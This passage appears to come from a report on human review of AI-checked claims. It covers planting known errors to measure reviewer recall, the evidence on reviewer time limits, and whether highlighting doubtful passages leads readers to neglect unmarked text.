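Planting known errors can help people catch rare ones. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags, so that screeners see threats more often and supervisors can measure how many they catch. Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea on a platform where people label medical images for prizes. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The platform mixed in images with known answers and gave feedback on them. People missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels when half of the known images showed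 cancerous cells than when 20% did. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

Planting errors adds reviewing time, and how much depends on how common the team wants errors to be in what the reviewer reads. If a sample of 200 unflagged claims contains three or four real errors, the team would need to add about 46 false claims for errors to make up a fifth of the total. At three minutes per claim, that adds more than two hours. To make half of the claims wrong, the team would need to add about 193.

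Planted errors that are as hard to find as real ones can measure the reviewer's recall as well as the checker's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", in which an organization periodically tests whether its staff depend too much on AI.

Limiting each reviewer's workload is simple, but the evidence for it is mixed. Beck and colleagues found that workers who spent longer on the task accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones, after allowing for differences such as age and attitudes to AI. The unadjusted correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that time pressure increased reliance on automation in some studies and reduced it in others.

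A lower limit also leaves more items unread. In two hours, a reviewer can check 40 claims at three minutes each or 24 at five minutes each. Suppose the claims are equally important and equally likely to be wrong. Even if reviewers repair every error they encounter at the slower pace, they will repair more in total only if they would repair fewer than 60% of those they encounter at the faster pace. Teams should therefore measure how many errors reviewers repair at different speeds before setting a limit.

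### Whether highlighting makes people neglect the rest

A common objection to marking doubtful passages is that readers will assume the unmarked ones are safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages in AI text, raises this objection to its own method, warning that it can leave a false claim unmarked when the model repeats that claim consistently. OpenAI likewise warns against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

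Some experiments support the objection indirectly. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlights that linked each answer to facts in the question made checking faster, but also made the students more inclined to believe an answer was right. These highlights marked supporting facts, so readers might respond differently to marks that flag possible errors.

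*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested three ways of showing uncertainty in answers to difficult medical questions. Accuracy was 65.7% without uncertainty information, 64.8% with marks on individual words, 64.6% with marks on relations between statements and 61.7% with a single score for the whole answer. None of the differences was significant, so the study found neither a benefit nor clear harm.

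There is also evidence for highlighting. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) cites an earlier study in which highlighting the source text reduced legal experts' editing time and increased their trust. More trust is an advantage only if the summaries are reliable. The Swedish breast-screening trial provides stronger evidence, because its software marked suspicious areas and its results were good, although the marks were only one part of what the trial tested.

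None of these results establishes how much highlighting some passages reduces attention to the rest. To test this directly, researchers could put errors in both highlighted and unhighlighted passages, then compare how many errors people catch in the unhighlighted passages with and without highlighting elsewhere in the text.

Even if people neglect unmarked passages, marking can still be worthwhile if the checker finds most of the errors. Suppose a report has 50 errors, and a reader without marks would catch half of them, or 25. If the checker marks 35 errors and the reader catches 80% of those, the total is 28, even if the reader ignores everything else. If the checker marks only 20, the reader catches 16 and has to find 9 of the other 30 to match the original 25. This calculation counts all errors equally, so it overstates the value of marking if the checker tends to miss the serious ones.

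Reviewers can also search some of the items that the checker didn't flag. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food-assistance payments, 19 jurisdictions reached the target when staff checked only the cases the AI flagged, and 26 did when staff also searched other cases. When the AI flagged a smaller share of the detectable errors, the first number fell to 17 and the second only to 25.

The report's design can make neglect less likely. *SpanUQ* recommends avoiding any visual style that implies someone has verified the unmarked text. In the bicycle-sharing report, for example, a green background for all 870 unflagged claims would be misleading. The report could use one label for the 200 claims that a person read and another for the other 670, such as "No problem flagged; not read by a person; about 10 are probably wrong."
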